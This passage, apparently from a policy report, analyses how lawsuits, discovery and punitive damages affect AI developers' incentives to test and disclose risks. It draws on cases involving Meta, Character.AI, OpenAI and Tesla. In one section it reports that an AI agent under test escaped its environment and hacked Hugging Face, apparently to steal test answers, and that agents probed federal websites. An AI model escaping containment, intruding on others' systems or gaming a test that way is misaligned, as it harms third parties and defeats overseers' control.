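Meta's research on young users became public much sooner. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies of Instagram. In one, about a third of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. State attorneys general announced an investigation that November, and dozens of states sued in 2023. As in most of the cases Shapira cites, news coverage came before the suits, and discovery then revealed more.

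A court filing that became public in November 2025 described a 2020 experiment by Meta and the research company Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta then cancelled further work, and that an employee compared keeping the result quiet to what tobacco companies had done. Meta said it stopped because the study's method was flawed.

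Two former Meta researchers told a US Senate committee in September 2025 that the company's lawyers had interfered with studies of children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on youth safety and similar issues since 2022. The next month a judge in Washington, D.C., rejected Meta's claim of privilege over messages in which lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings that might increase the company's liability. Meta called these routine legal discussions and said nobody had deleted any findings.

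A central question in the 2026 trial became what Meta knew and when. The documents also helped outsiders assess the settlement. Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, another guest on Hendrix's podcast, said material from discovery showed that very few users change default settings. She therefore expected little from a requirement to remind teenagers that they can switch feeds.

The Meta case is better evidence than the tobacco case that exposure can affect a rich firm while the people responsible are still there. But Meta also faced thousands of private claims and a very large demand from the states, so nobody can say how much of its response was due to the exposure of its documents.

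### What organisations learn from being sued

Senior managers can also learn from lawsuits what their own staff have not told them. If small risks go unaddressed because the people in charge never hear about them, this could matter even when the damages are trivial.

Joanna Schwartz studied whether hospitals and police departments learn from lawsuits. For the hospital study, she interviewed 35 people in depth and surveyed more than 400 staff responsible for risk and patient safety. Most hospitals made some effort to learn from suits. One noticed a cluster of claims over pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs) and changed its procedures. Its risk manager called the changes "hugely effective" at reducing injuries and claims.

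Few police departments did the same. In *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence*, Schwartz examined 26 law enforcement agencies and found that officials rarely had much useful information about suits against their officers. She told Michigan Public (2023) that city lawyers often did not tell the police what they learned from the suits they handled. Clarke writes in *'Silos' Can Keep Police Departments From Knowledge of Extent of Police Abuse* that the lawyers did this deliberately, because they believed a department that knew about earlier misconduct would be easier to hold liable.

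Departments that examined the suits against them found useful patterns. One traced a cluster of suits over head injuries to officers on the night shift at a single station. After retraining and closer supervision, both blows to the head and suits declined.

Hospitals and police departments learned more from the allegations and evidence in lawsuits than from the size of payouts, which they did not much trust as a measure of how badly someone had behaved. A payout depends largely on how seriously the victim was hurt, so a minor lapse that disables a child costs more than gross negligence that shortens an old patient's life by a day. A rich firm could also learn from the allegations and evidence in a suit whose cost it would never notice, provided its lawyers passed the information on.

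But lawsuits are a poor way to find out how common a problem is. In a 2002 survey, about 580,000 people in the United States believed that the police had used force against them improperly, and only 1.3% of them had sued. Evidence from a suit may also be years old, so an AI developer could end up learning about a model it no longer offers.

### When it pays not to know

If a developer's findings can end up in front of a jury, it may prefer not to have them. Steven Shavell analysed the decision to find out about a danger in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Before a firm chooses how careful to be, it can pay for a study of how much harm its product could do. The study is worth

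V = A − (s · A_S + d · A_D)

A is the expected cost of precautions and accidents if the firm chooses its precautions without the study. A_S is the expected cost if the firm knows the product is relatively safe, and A_D is the expected cost if it knows the product is dangerous. The probability that the product is relatively safe is s, and the probability that it is dangerous is d. If the firm pays for all the harm it causes, V is also the study's value to society.

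Suppose a model has a one in five chance of being dangerous, and an accident would cause $5 billion of harm if it is and $500 million if it isn't. Precautions cost $40 million and cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 0.5%. Without a study, the firm skips them, because they would save it only $21 million on average. A study lets the firm take precautions only if the model is dangerous, which lowers its expected cost from $28 million to $21 million. The firm should therefore be willing to pay up to $7 million for the study.

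*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes Shavell's results, which show that strict liability gives firms the right incentive to learn about risks. Under negligence, the incentive depends on the details of the rule. Ignorance lowers the standard a firm has to meet if courts expect only the precautions that made sense given what the firm knew, but it does not help if courts treat the failure to investigate as careless in itself. Kaplow and Shavell found that negligence can also make firms investigate too much, because a firm avoids liability altogether if it discovers what care the law requires and takes it.

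Bajtelsmit and Thistle add that a firm can benefit from not knowing how dangerous its product is, because it can buy insurance before it finds out. This matters most for firms that fear large losses, so it should matter less for the richest developers.

These models assume that courts work perfectly. In practice, the firm's own study may be the evidence that wins the case against it. Suppose the firm would normally pay for half of its accidents, but would pay for all of them if the study had found the product dangerous. The table compares its expected costs, excluding the price of the study.

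| Who bears the cost | Without the study | With the study |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that pays for every accident | $28 million | $21 million |
| Firm that pays for half, or for all if its study found danger | $14 million | $17 million |
| Society, in both cases | $28 million | $21 million |

The second firm would refuse even a free study, although society would gain $7 million from it. If the study had a bad result, the firm would take the precautions, so the exposure of documents would work as intended. But the firm can foresee this, so it never runs the study, regardless of its wealth.

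Brown & Williamson's plan for its files and the advice of Meta's lawyers suggest that some companies reason this way. The evidence from hospitals is more reassuring. Joanna Schwartz found evidence that malpractice suits do not necessarily prevent open discussion of mistakes, although many doctors believe that the suits lead staff to hide them. She also cites a 2005 review by the law professor Tom Baker, who could find no research testing that belief. However, the law protects many of hospitals' internal reviews from plaintiffs, so hospitals may not be a good guide to AI developers.

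### Developers that publish their own findings

AI developers publish a good deal of what plaintiffs would otherwise need discovery to get. They release system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what they found, and sometimes report incidents. Plaintiffs can quote these documents in a complaint, before a judge has decided whether the case can go ahead.

The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 were concerned that "rogue" agents might commit computer crimes. To support this concern, they cited OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Iowa made a separate claim over the way OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

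A developer reading those complaints could decide to publish less. A competitor that did not disclose a similar incident would give the states nothing to quote, and might never face a suit that reached discovery. A company could also keep running its tests but discuss the results only in meetings, without writing them down, which would make it harder for its own engineers to learn from them.

Staying silent about bad test results also carries risks for a developer. The main charge in the state suits is that OpenAI presented its products as safe when they were not. A developer that publishes its bad results is harder to accuse of deception, because what it tells the public is closer to what it knows. The suits also draw on warnings from whistleblowers, and an engineer can testify about a test that nobody wrote down. If the developer acted on the result, a published test is also evidence of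 reasonable care.

Whether a developer gains from being open therefore depends largely on what it does about the dangers it finds. The record helps its defence if it fixes them, but could be the strongest evidence against it if it launches anyway. Developers in a race are the most likely to launch anyway, so they have the most reason to avoid looking for dangers.

### Protecting honest tests without hiding the results

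One solution is to protect the analysis of a failure from disclosure, but not the facts. Under a 2005 federal law, US hospitals can send their reviews of mistakes to specialist patient-safety organisations, and plaintiffs usually cannot obtain those reviews. Patients can still get their medical records and question the staff. A similar rule for AI could protect engineers' frank discussion of why a safeguard failed, but leave the test results and the logs of what the model did available to victims. If the protection also covered the results, developers could use it to hide anything embarrassing.

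Courts could also discourage defendants from staying ignorant of the harm they cause. In *Monell's Untapped Potential* (2025), Joanna Schwartz proposes that victims of police misconduct sue cities whose police departments disregarded earlier lawsuits. Federal appeals courts already accept a failure to investigate citizens' complaints as grounds for holding a city liable. If courts treated developers the same way, a developer would gain little by ignoring repeated reports of harm.

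The European Union is about to test a third approach, which penalises companies for withholding evidence. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. European courts have traditionally given plaintiffs far less access to a company's files than American discovery does. Under the new rules, a court can order a company to disclose evidence once the victim shows that the claim is plausible, according to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*. If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence it has, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company can try to disprove this, as the National Law Review explains.

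The presumption makes a company that hides a bad test result more likely to be held liable, which raises its expected damages. But a company that never ran the test has no result to withhold. Other parts of the directive reduce the advantage of not testing. A court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules, so skipping a test that those rules require could count against the company. The court can presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, although the victim must still show that they are likely. A company that argues the defect was undiscoverable must show that science at the time could not have revealed it, regardless of what its own staff knew.

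Victims will probably get less evidence than they would through American discovery. Courts can order only necessary and proportionate disclosure, and they can protect trade secrets. The EU has similar rules for competition cases, and its highest court has said that national judges in those cases may reject vague requests as "fishing expeditions", according to Mondaq's *CJEU Clarifies the Standard for Accessing Evidence in Competition Damages Cases*.

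Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December.

The directive also leaves out some of the accidents that most worry AI researchers. It compensates only individuals, so a company could not use it if a worm destroyed its machines. It also would not normally cover a worm that escaped from an internal test, because the developer would not have put the model on the market. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but formally withdrew it in October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents with AI agents, some during testing, have revived the debate. In late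 October 2026 members of the European Parliament were still divided over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

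## What followed when AI developers were sued

A family's lawsuit against an AI developer can lead to government action. An attorney general can take facts from the family's complaint, which is usually public, adopt its legal argument and sue on behalf of a whole state. Agencies can open inquiries, and legislators can invite the parents to testify. If a family is certain to win $10 million and its suit has a 1% chance of leading to a $2 billion payment to a state, the suit's expected cost to the developer is $30 million, three times what it would owe the family.

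Within 15 months of the first suit against OpenAI over a teenager's death, ten states had also sued the company.

### From one family to ten states

The earliest of these cases concerned Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, in federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. The defendants argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's words as speech. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument so early in the case and allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to go ahead, including claims that the app was a defectively designed product. The ruling encouraged other families, because courts had usually declined to treat software as a product. In January 2026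 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son had killed himself at 16, and they alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. Other families also sued, and many of their cases are now part of a coordinated California proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, in which one court handles the questions the suits have in common. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that helped bring the first suits against Character.AI, expected three more cases to join in October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died after three months of conversations with ChatGPT. The other two plaintiffs say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, from which they are recovering.

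On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already been investigating the company and had widened the investigation to possible crimes, as Rohrer (2026) reported in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) draws heavily on private suits. Its account of Adam Raine's death cites his parents' complaint, and its account of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University cites a suit that a victim's widow had filed three weeks earlier. The private complaints quoted conversations with ChatGPT, so the state could use those conversations without waiting for discovery. Much of the other material in the state's complaint came from press reports and academic studies.

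Florida also adopted the families' legal theories. It alleges negligence, defective design and failure to warn as well as breaches of its consumer-protection statute, so its suit is partly a tort case. Lawyers from Keller Postman, a private firm known for mass litigation, are working for Florida's attorney general and signed the complaint alongside the state's own lawyers. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios that with Congress gridlocked, firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general".

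A state can claim far more than a family can. Florida's statute allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and the state alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the penalties could reach $200 million. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. That could matter more to him than a payment by the company, though companies often cover such costs for their executives.

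Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but Bernard and Hendrix found that they share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. Counting Florida's, nine state courts therefore have the same legal theory before them, and OpenAI would have to defeat it in all of them to be safe. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all eight states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and that the Canadian province of British Columbia had sued the month before.

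Oregon followed on 17 November with a claim for $2.035 billion (Oregon Department of Justice, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, 2026). The state's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that no particular incident in Oregon had led to the suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). He was responding to incidents across the country, so a death in California can contribute to a claim in Oregon, and to his office's concern that technology was outpacing consumer protection. The claim is about 200 times the $10 million award in the earlier example, but only 0.24% of the $850 billion that Florida said OpenAI was worth.

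### Why the larger claims may not prevent the next injury

A developer has a reason to prevent an injury only if the injury would increase what it pays. The first few deaths linked to ChatGPT probably made state suits much more likely. Now that ten states have sued over the same product, one more death may add little to their claims. The 1% chance in the earlier example would then apply to the first families who sue but hardly at all to later ones.

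Consumer-protection suits also punish misleading statements, so a developer can reduce its exposure by promising less, without making its model safer. Uthmeier's demands include "Stop calling it safe," which is also the title of the article in which Stan (2026) reported it. More honest advertising would help parents decide whether to let a child use ChatGPT, but it would not protect a stranger whom a user attacks with the chatbot's help.

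Public action can also begin without a private suit. On 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general warned OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and eight other companies about chatbots that behaved sexually towards children. Their main evidence was a set of internal Meta documents that allowed its AI assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). Reuters had published the contents of those documents earlier that month, and this leak prompted public action as a family's complaint did in Florida.

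### What the companies changed

Character.AI and OpenAI changed their products while the suits were under way. The table lists the main changes alongside the suits and other pressures.

| Date | Suit or public pressure | Change to the product |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies | Character.AI announces suicide-prevention messages and other protections for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character Technologies, and the Texas attorney general opens an investigation | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
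| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI says it will introduce parental controls |
| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven companies about their chatbots and children | |
| 16 September 2025 | Garcia and Adam Raine's father testify in the US Senate | OpenAI says it is building age prediction |
| 29 September 2025 | | OpenAI releases parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots | |
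| 29 October 2025 | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |
| January 2026 | Character Technologies and Google agree to settle with families | OpenAI starts to roll out age prediction |
| August 2026 | Meta settles with the states over social media | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens |

OpenAI's parental controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, restrict some features and get an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI also uses a person's behaviour to estimate whether they are under 18, and applies stricter rules if so. Character.AI went much further and stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

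The states suing OpenAI consider its measures weak. Florida objects that parents get alerts only if a teenager's account is linked to theirs, and that linking is optional. Oregon's lawyers allege that users can easily get around the stronger protections in ChatGPT for Teens, and that it did not alert parents when a child asked about suicide or eating disorders. OpenAI says its protections for young people lead the industry. Neither side has shown whether fewer teenagers have come to harm since the changes.

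### Did the suits cause the changes?

The case that lawsuits led AI developers to change their products is strongest for parental controls. The Raines asked the court to order OpenAI to introduce parental controls and age checks. OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued and released them 34 days later. It also introduced a looser version of the age checks, and both changes came before any judge had ruled.

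However, thirty-four days is a short time to design and release such a feature, so OpenAI may have started work on it before the suit. It was already adjusting ChatGPT for vulnerable users. On 4 August 2025, three weeks before the Raines sued, it announced reminders to take a break during long conversations. The suit may therefore have sped up a change OpenAI would have made anyway.

The Raines' suit was one of several pressures that arrived within seven weeks, along with the attorneys general's warning, the FTC inquiry, the Senate hearing and California's new law. That law requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation sue. A company preparing for it would have made some of the same changes even if no family had sued.

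But these pressures came partly from the suits themselves. Two of the parents who testified in the Senate were plaintiffs, and Garcia had campaigned for the California law. Newspapers could report what ChatGPT had told Adam Raine in such detail partly because his parents quoted it in their complaint. Treating the press and the legislators as separate causes would therefore credit them with some of the effect of litigation. The 25 August letter from the attorneys general and the Meta leak that prompted it are better examples of separate causes.

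Meta offers a rough comparison because it responded to a news story rather than a family's suit over a chatbot. About two weeks after Reuters published Meta's internal rules, the company said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and discussions of self-harm. But Meta was already defending thousands of suits over social media, so its response is weak evidence of how a developer behaves when it has nothing to fear from courts.

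Character.AI's history suggests that regulators did more than damages to make it end open-ended chats for minors, its largest change. After Garcia sued, the company added warnings, a separate model for teenagers and reports for parents, but it kept its teenage users for another year. It kept them even after Judge Conway's ruling in May 2025 made a large award much more likely. It ended the chats only after the FTC had started asking questions, California had passed its law and two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors. In its announcement, the company cited news reports and regulators' questions but not the families' suits. That omission is weak evidence, because a defendant has good reason not to say that a suit made it change its product, but the timing also suggests that regulators mattered more.

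Character.AI is also a poor test of how rich firms behave. It was a start-up that several large awards could have ruined, and it said minors made up less than a tenth of its users. By giving them up, it lost relatively little and removed much of its legal risk. OpenAI, which is far richer, has kept teenagers on ChatGPT and built a version for them.

The suits probably led OpenAI to make its changes sooner and influenced what they were, but the money at stake probably played a small part. OpenAI announced parental controls on the day it was sued, years before it could have had to pay anything. A $10 million award would not have worried a company of its size, but headlines about a dead child, and the prospect that regulators and states would act on them, could have.

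### Changes to testing and release

Nearly all these changes protect the people who use a chatbot. They do not reduce the risk that a criminal uses a model to attack someone else, or that a model causes damage before its release. To affect those risks, a suit would have to change how a developer tests its models or decides when to release them. There are a few possible examples.

The coordinated California cases concern GPT-4o, a model that many users found unusually warm and critics found too eager to agree. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, while the suits were under way, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company had first removed the model in August 2025, before the Raines sued, but brought it back within days because users protested. The idea of retiring GPT-4o therefore did not come from the suits, though they may have made OpenAI less willing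 to keep it.

OpenAI's response to its agents' hacking is a better candidate. In July 2026 it was testing how well an agent could exploit security flaws. The agent broke out of the test environment and spent several days hacking into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI worked out that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and told the FBI. This account comes from a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues sent Altman on 3 August, which drew on press reports and statements by the two companies.

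The attorneys general warned that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. They told it to preserve 11 categories of material, including earlier warnings about its tests, and not to punish whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop testing whether its models could carry out complex attacks until it showed that it could run such tests safely. Alabama then issued a subpoena, which its attorney general announced on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

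OpenAI stopped developing its models twice during these months. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reports that the first halt came in July, after the Hugging Face attack became public. The attorneys general had not yet sent their letter, so it cannot have caused that halt. Florida's suit was already pending, but it concerned ChatGPT's effect on users and its advertising.

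The second halt came in late September, after the letter and the subpoena, so fear of litigation may have contributed. But OpenAI announced the halt within hours of disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites, and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Condon describes pressure from lawmakers and technical experts to slow down, and mentions no lawsuit. The halt also went beyond what the attorneys general had requested, since they had asked OpenAI to stop certain tests but had not asked it to stop training. Interrupting the training of its main models could easily cost OpenAI more than a family's award, so small damages are unlikely to explain the halt.

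Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Uthmeier asked the Florida court to make the voluntary halt binding by barring the company from developing new models without independent safeguards. Some of the October suits make similar demands about AI that improves itself, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Within a few months, litigation that began over harm to teenagers had expanded to include states' demands for limits on developing frontier models.

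The letter from the attorneys general could give developers another reason not to look for dangers. Stopping a badly contained hacking test prevents an accident like the one at Hugging Face, but a developer that ran fewer hacking tests would know less about what criminals could do with its models. The attorneys general left room for OpenAI to resume its tests, but a cautious legal department might prefer that it didn't.

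The clearest agreement between public authorities and a developer about releasing models arose from a corporate reorganisation. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to reorganise its business so that it could raise money more easily, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the plan. On 5 September they wrote to the company about deaths linked to ChatGPT, including that of a young Californian. In October they let the reorganisation go ahead, on conditions that preserved a safety committee and the authority it had held since 2024 to halt a release. The Raines' suit may have given the attorneys general more leverage, but OpenAI negotiated with them because it needed their consent, and a family suing for damages has no comparable power over the company.

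### What developers ask legislators for

Companies' statements to legislators are indirect evidence of how much they worry about liability, because a firm that considered damages trivial would have little reason to seek protection from them.

In April 2026 *Wired* reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. One example would be someone using a model to make a biological weapon. A developer would not be liable if it had published reports on its safety practices and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI said this approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. It also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed the bill and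 argued that developers should remain accountable.

The bill would have removed the incentive in the testing example. If the $5 billion accident fell under the bill, a developer that was merely careless would owe no damages, so the tests would save it no money. It would run them only for other reasons, such as fear that a court would consider skipping them reckless.

OpenAI's support for the bill suggests that it takes liability for a disaster seriously. It is much weaker evidence of how OpenAI regards a $10 million claim, because the bill would not have affected a suit over one death. It is also weak evidence of how strongly OpenAI feels, since supporting a bill is cheap. A campaign that cost $1 million and had a 5% chance of removing $100 million in expected damages would be worth $5 million to a developer, which could rationally pay for it without changing how it tests its models.

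Anthropic has also sought some protection from state law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would have overridden some state laws on AI. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The draft is weaker evidence of concern about damages than the Illinois bill, because Congress can override a state's safety rules and still let injured people sue for negligence, and because a developer might simply want to follow one set of rules instead of fifty.

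Axios reports that a Senate bill on children's safety would require large online services to take reasonable care in designing features that keep minors engaged. The House passed its own bill, the KIDS Act, without that requirement. A statutory duty of care would make it easier for the families to argue that a company owed its young users protection, which they now have to establish case by case.

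Companies that have been sued also ask for rules that bind their competitors. After the October suits, OpenAI said it wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole AI industry and "not just one company". In August, after agreeing to new protections for teenagers, Meta urged its rivals to adopt similar ones, according to Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). A company that has to restrict its own product loses users to less restricted competitors, so it gains if the law restricts them all. A suit against one developer can therefore give it a reason to ask for rules that also bind the others, even though the suit itself cannot impose them.

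## Punitive damages

A firm that pays for only some of the accidents it causes has too little reason to prevent them. Courts can correct this by charging it more than the harm in the cases that victims win. Let q be the firm's chance of being held liable and D the harm. If the court orders total damages T, the firm should expect to pay q · T for each accident, which equals the harm when

T = D / q

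Compensation makes up D of this total, so the punitive part is (1 − q) / q times compensation. A firm that pays for half of its accidents should owe punitive damages equal to the compensation, and one that pays for a tenth should owe nine times the compensation. In *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, Calandrillo traces the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote that a punishment must increase to offset the chance of escaping it.

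In the testing example, the tests cost $40 million and would save the developer $75 million if it paid for every accident. If it pays for only one in ten, they save it $7.5 million. Punitive damages equal to compensation would raise the saving to $15 million, and the developer would still skip the tests. It would start running them once punitive damages reached about 4.3 times compensation. Punitive damages of nine times compensation would restore the full $75 million saving.

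The firm must be able to pay the multiplied sum. If an accident does $5 billion of harm and damages are ten times that, the firm owes $50 billion, which Alphabet could probably raise but a start-up could not.

A legal cap on the ratio of punitive damages to compensation therefore limits how far courts can make up for low odds. The table applies several caps to the testing example.

| Largest punitive award | Lowest chance of being held liable at which expected damages can equal the harm | Lowest chance at which the developer runs the tests |
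|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 53% |
| Equal to compensation | 50% | 27% |
| Three times compensation | 25% | 13% |
| Nine times compensation | 10% | 5% |

The chance that a defendant has to pay is often below 10%. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, so punitive damages would have to be at least 49 times compensation to make up for those who don't. If a developer paid for one AI-assisted theft in a hundred, punitive damages would have to be 99 times compensation. A race between developers raises the required multiple further. If testing also meant losing $60 million of sales to a rival, and the developer paid for one accident in ten, it would run the tests only if punitive damages exceeded about 12 times compensation.

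### What the law asks instead

American courts award punitive damages mainly to punish, so they usually require malice or recklessness (disregard of a known, serious risk), even when a firm rarely gets caught.

Calandrillo thinks the outrageousness of a firm's conduct is the wrong test for punitive damages. Under that test, a merely careless firm that usually escapes liability pays too little, while one that behaves outrageously but always pays for the harm it causes may pay too much, which raises prices and discourages useful activity. Polinsky and Shavell add that punishing a company often fails to punish the people responsible, because shareholders and customers bear the cost.

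The recklessness requirement also makes punitive damages rarer than the formula assumes. Suppose the developer pays for one accident in ten, and juries award punitive damages of nine times compensation in only a fifth of the cases it loses. The tests would then save the developer $21 million, much less than they cost.

The recklessness test gives firms another reason not to study dangers. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that what a developer finds can expose it to punitive damages as well as compensation. In the earlier example of a study that shows whether a model is dangerous, a firm that pays for every accident expects to lose $28 million without the study and $21 million with it. If juries added punitive damages of nine times compensation whenever the study had found danger, even though the firm then took precautions, its expected loss with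 the study would rise to $66 million. The firm would refuse the study even if it were free. Juries should be less willing to call a firm reckless if it acted on what it found, but a firm deciding whether to commission the study cannot count on that.

### The Supreme Court's limits

Since the 1990s the US Supreme Court has held that a grossly excessive punitive award violates the defendant's constitutional right to due process. Four of its rulings matter most here.

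| Case | Compensation | Punitive award under review | What the Court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BMW v. Gore* (1996) | $4,000 | $2 million | Excessive. Judges should consider how bad the conduct was, the ratio to the harm, and the penalties for similar misconduct |
| *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) | $1 million | $145 million | Excessive. Few awards of ten times compensation or more will be constitutional |
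| *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) | $821,000 | $79.5 million | A jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case |
| *Exxon v. Baker* (2008) | $507.5 million | $2.5 billion | Under maritime law, punitive damages could not exceed compensation |

The BMW case shows how much the Court's approach differs from the economists'. BMW had sold a repainted car as new, causing the buyer a loss of about $4,000. It had done the same with roughly a thousand other cars, and the jury awarded $4 million, apparently by multiplying the buyer's loss by the number of cars. Alabama's highest court halved the award because some of the cars had been sold in other states. The Supreme Court still found it excessive, although most of the other buyers would probably never have discovered the repainting.

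*Philip Morris*, the case in which Polinsky and Shavell filed their brief, conflicts more directly with multiplying damages. The reason for multiplying them is that other victims will never collect. The Court lets jurors consider harm to others when they judge how bad the conduct was, but doesn't let them punish the company for that harm. A lawyer who asked for nine times compensation because nine other victims had not sued would give the company grounds to appeal.

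The Court says it has set no mathematical formula for the ratio, though Calandrillo cites research suggesting that lower courts tend to apply one. Defendants also ask judges to apply one. After a second jury found that Tesla should pay a former factory worker for racist abuse, Tesla asked the judge to cut the punitive award to nine times compensation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Court also said in *State Farm* that when compensation is already substantial, an equal punitive award may be the most the Constitution allows. Compensation for a death is often substantial. With an equal award, a developer that pays for one accident in ten saves only $15 million by running the tests, so it skips them.

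States add their own limits. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, with exceptions. A few states, including Nebraska and Washington, ordinarily do not allow punitive damages.

Many courts let the jury hear how rich the defendant is. Alabama's highest court has called a defendant's finances essential to reviewing an award, and the judge in the Exxon case told jurors to consider the company's wealth. Calandrillo objects that this makes the award depend on who the defendant is rather than what it did. The effect of wealth on awards is limited, however, because the Supreme Court has said that wealth cannot justify an otherwise unconstitutional award. To cost Alphabet 1% of its market value over a $10 million death, a jury would have to award punitive damages of about 3,600 times compensation. At nine times, the family would receive $100 million in total,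 less than two hours of Alphabet's revenue. That could still be enough to deter Alphabet if it paid for at least one such death in ten, but it would not satisfy jurors who wanted the award to hurt the company.

### States with and without punitive damages

In *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, Viscusi compared states that allowed punitive damages with states that did not. He looked at accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries, insurers' results and other measures, and found no significant deterrent effect on any of them. He concluded that punitive damages mostly impose random costs on companies.

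Randomness would explain the result if careful firms paid punitive damages as often as careless ones, because the damages would then give firms no reason to take more care. An unpredictable award can otherwise still deter, since a firm can respond to the average.

As with caps on damages, comparing states reveals little about carmakers and other firms that sell the same product nationwide. It is a fairer test of hospitals and chemical plants, which can take less care in one state than in another. But even in those places, most injuries come from ordinary carelessness, for which no state awards punitive damages. Even if punitive damages prevented a good share of reckless accidents, the total might barely change. The study could easily have missed an effect of that size because it had so few states on one side of the comparison.

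### Tesla's Autopilot verdict

A recent case shows how a large punitive award can affect a rich firm. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

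McGee admitted that he had been distracted and settled separately with the victims, according to Fortune (2025). In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% to blame. That made Tesla liable for about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

The punitive award was 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation. Under the formula, that ratio would be correct if Tesla expected to pay for about one such crash in six. The jury's task was to judge Tesla's conduct, so its award would match the true odds only by coincidence.

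The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. On 9 July James Uthmeier, the Florida attorney general who had sued OpenAI less than six weeks earlier, asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times compensation. In a brief that Alabama and Georgia joined, he argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. With that limit, Tesla would owe about $172 million. If the court removed the punitive damages entirely, Tesla would owe $43 million, less than the $60 million settlement it refused.

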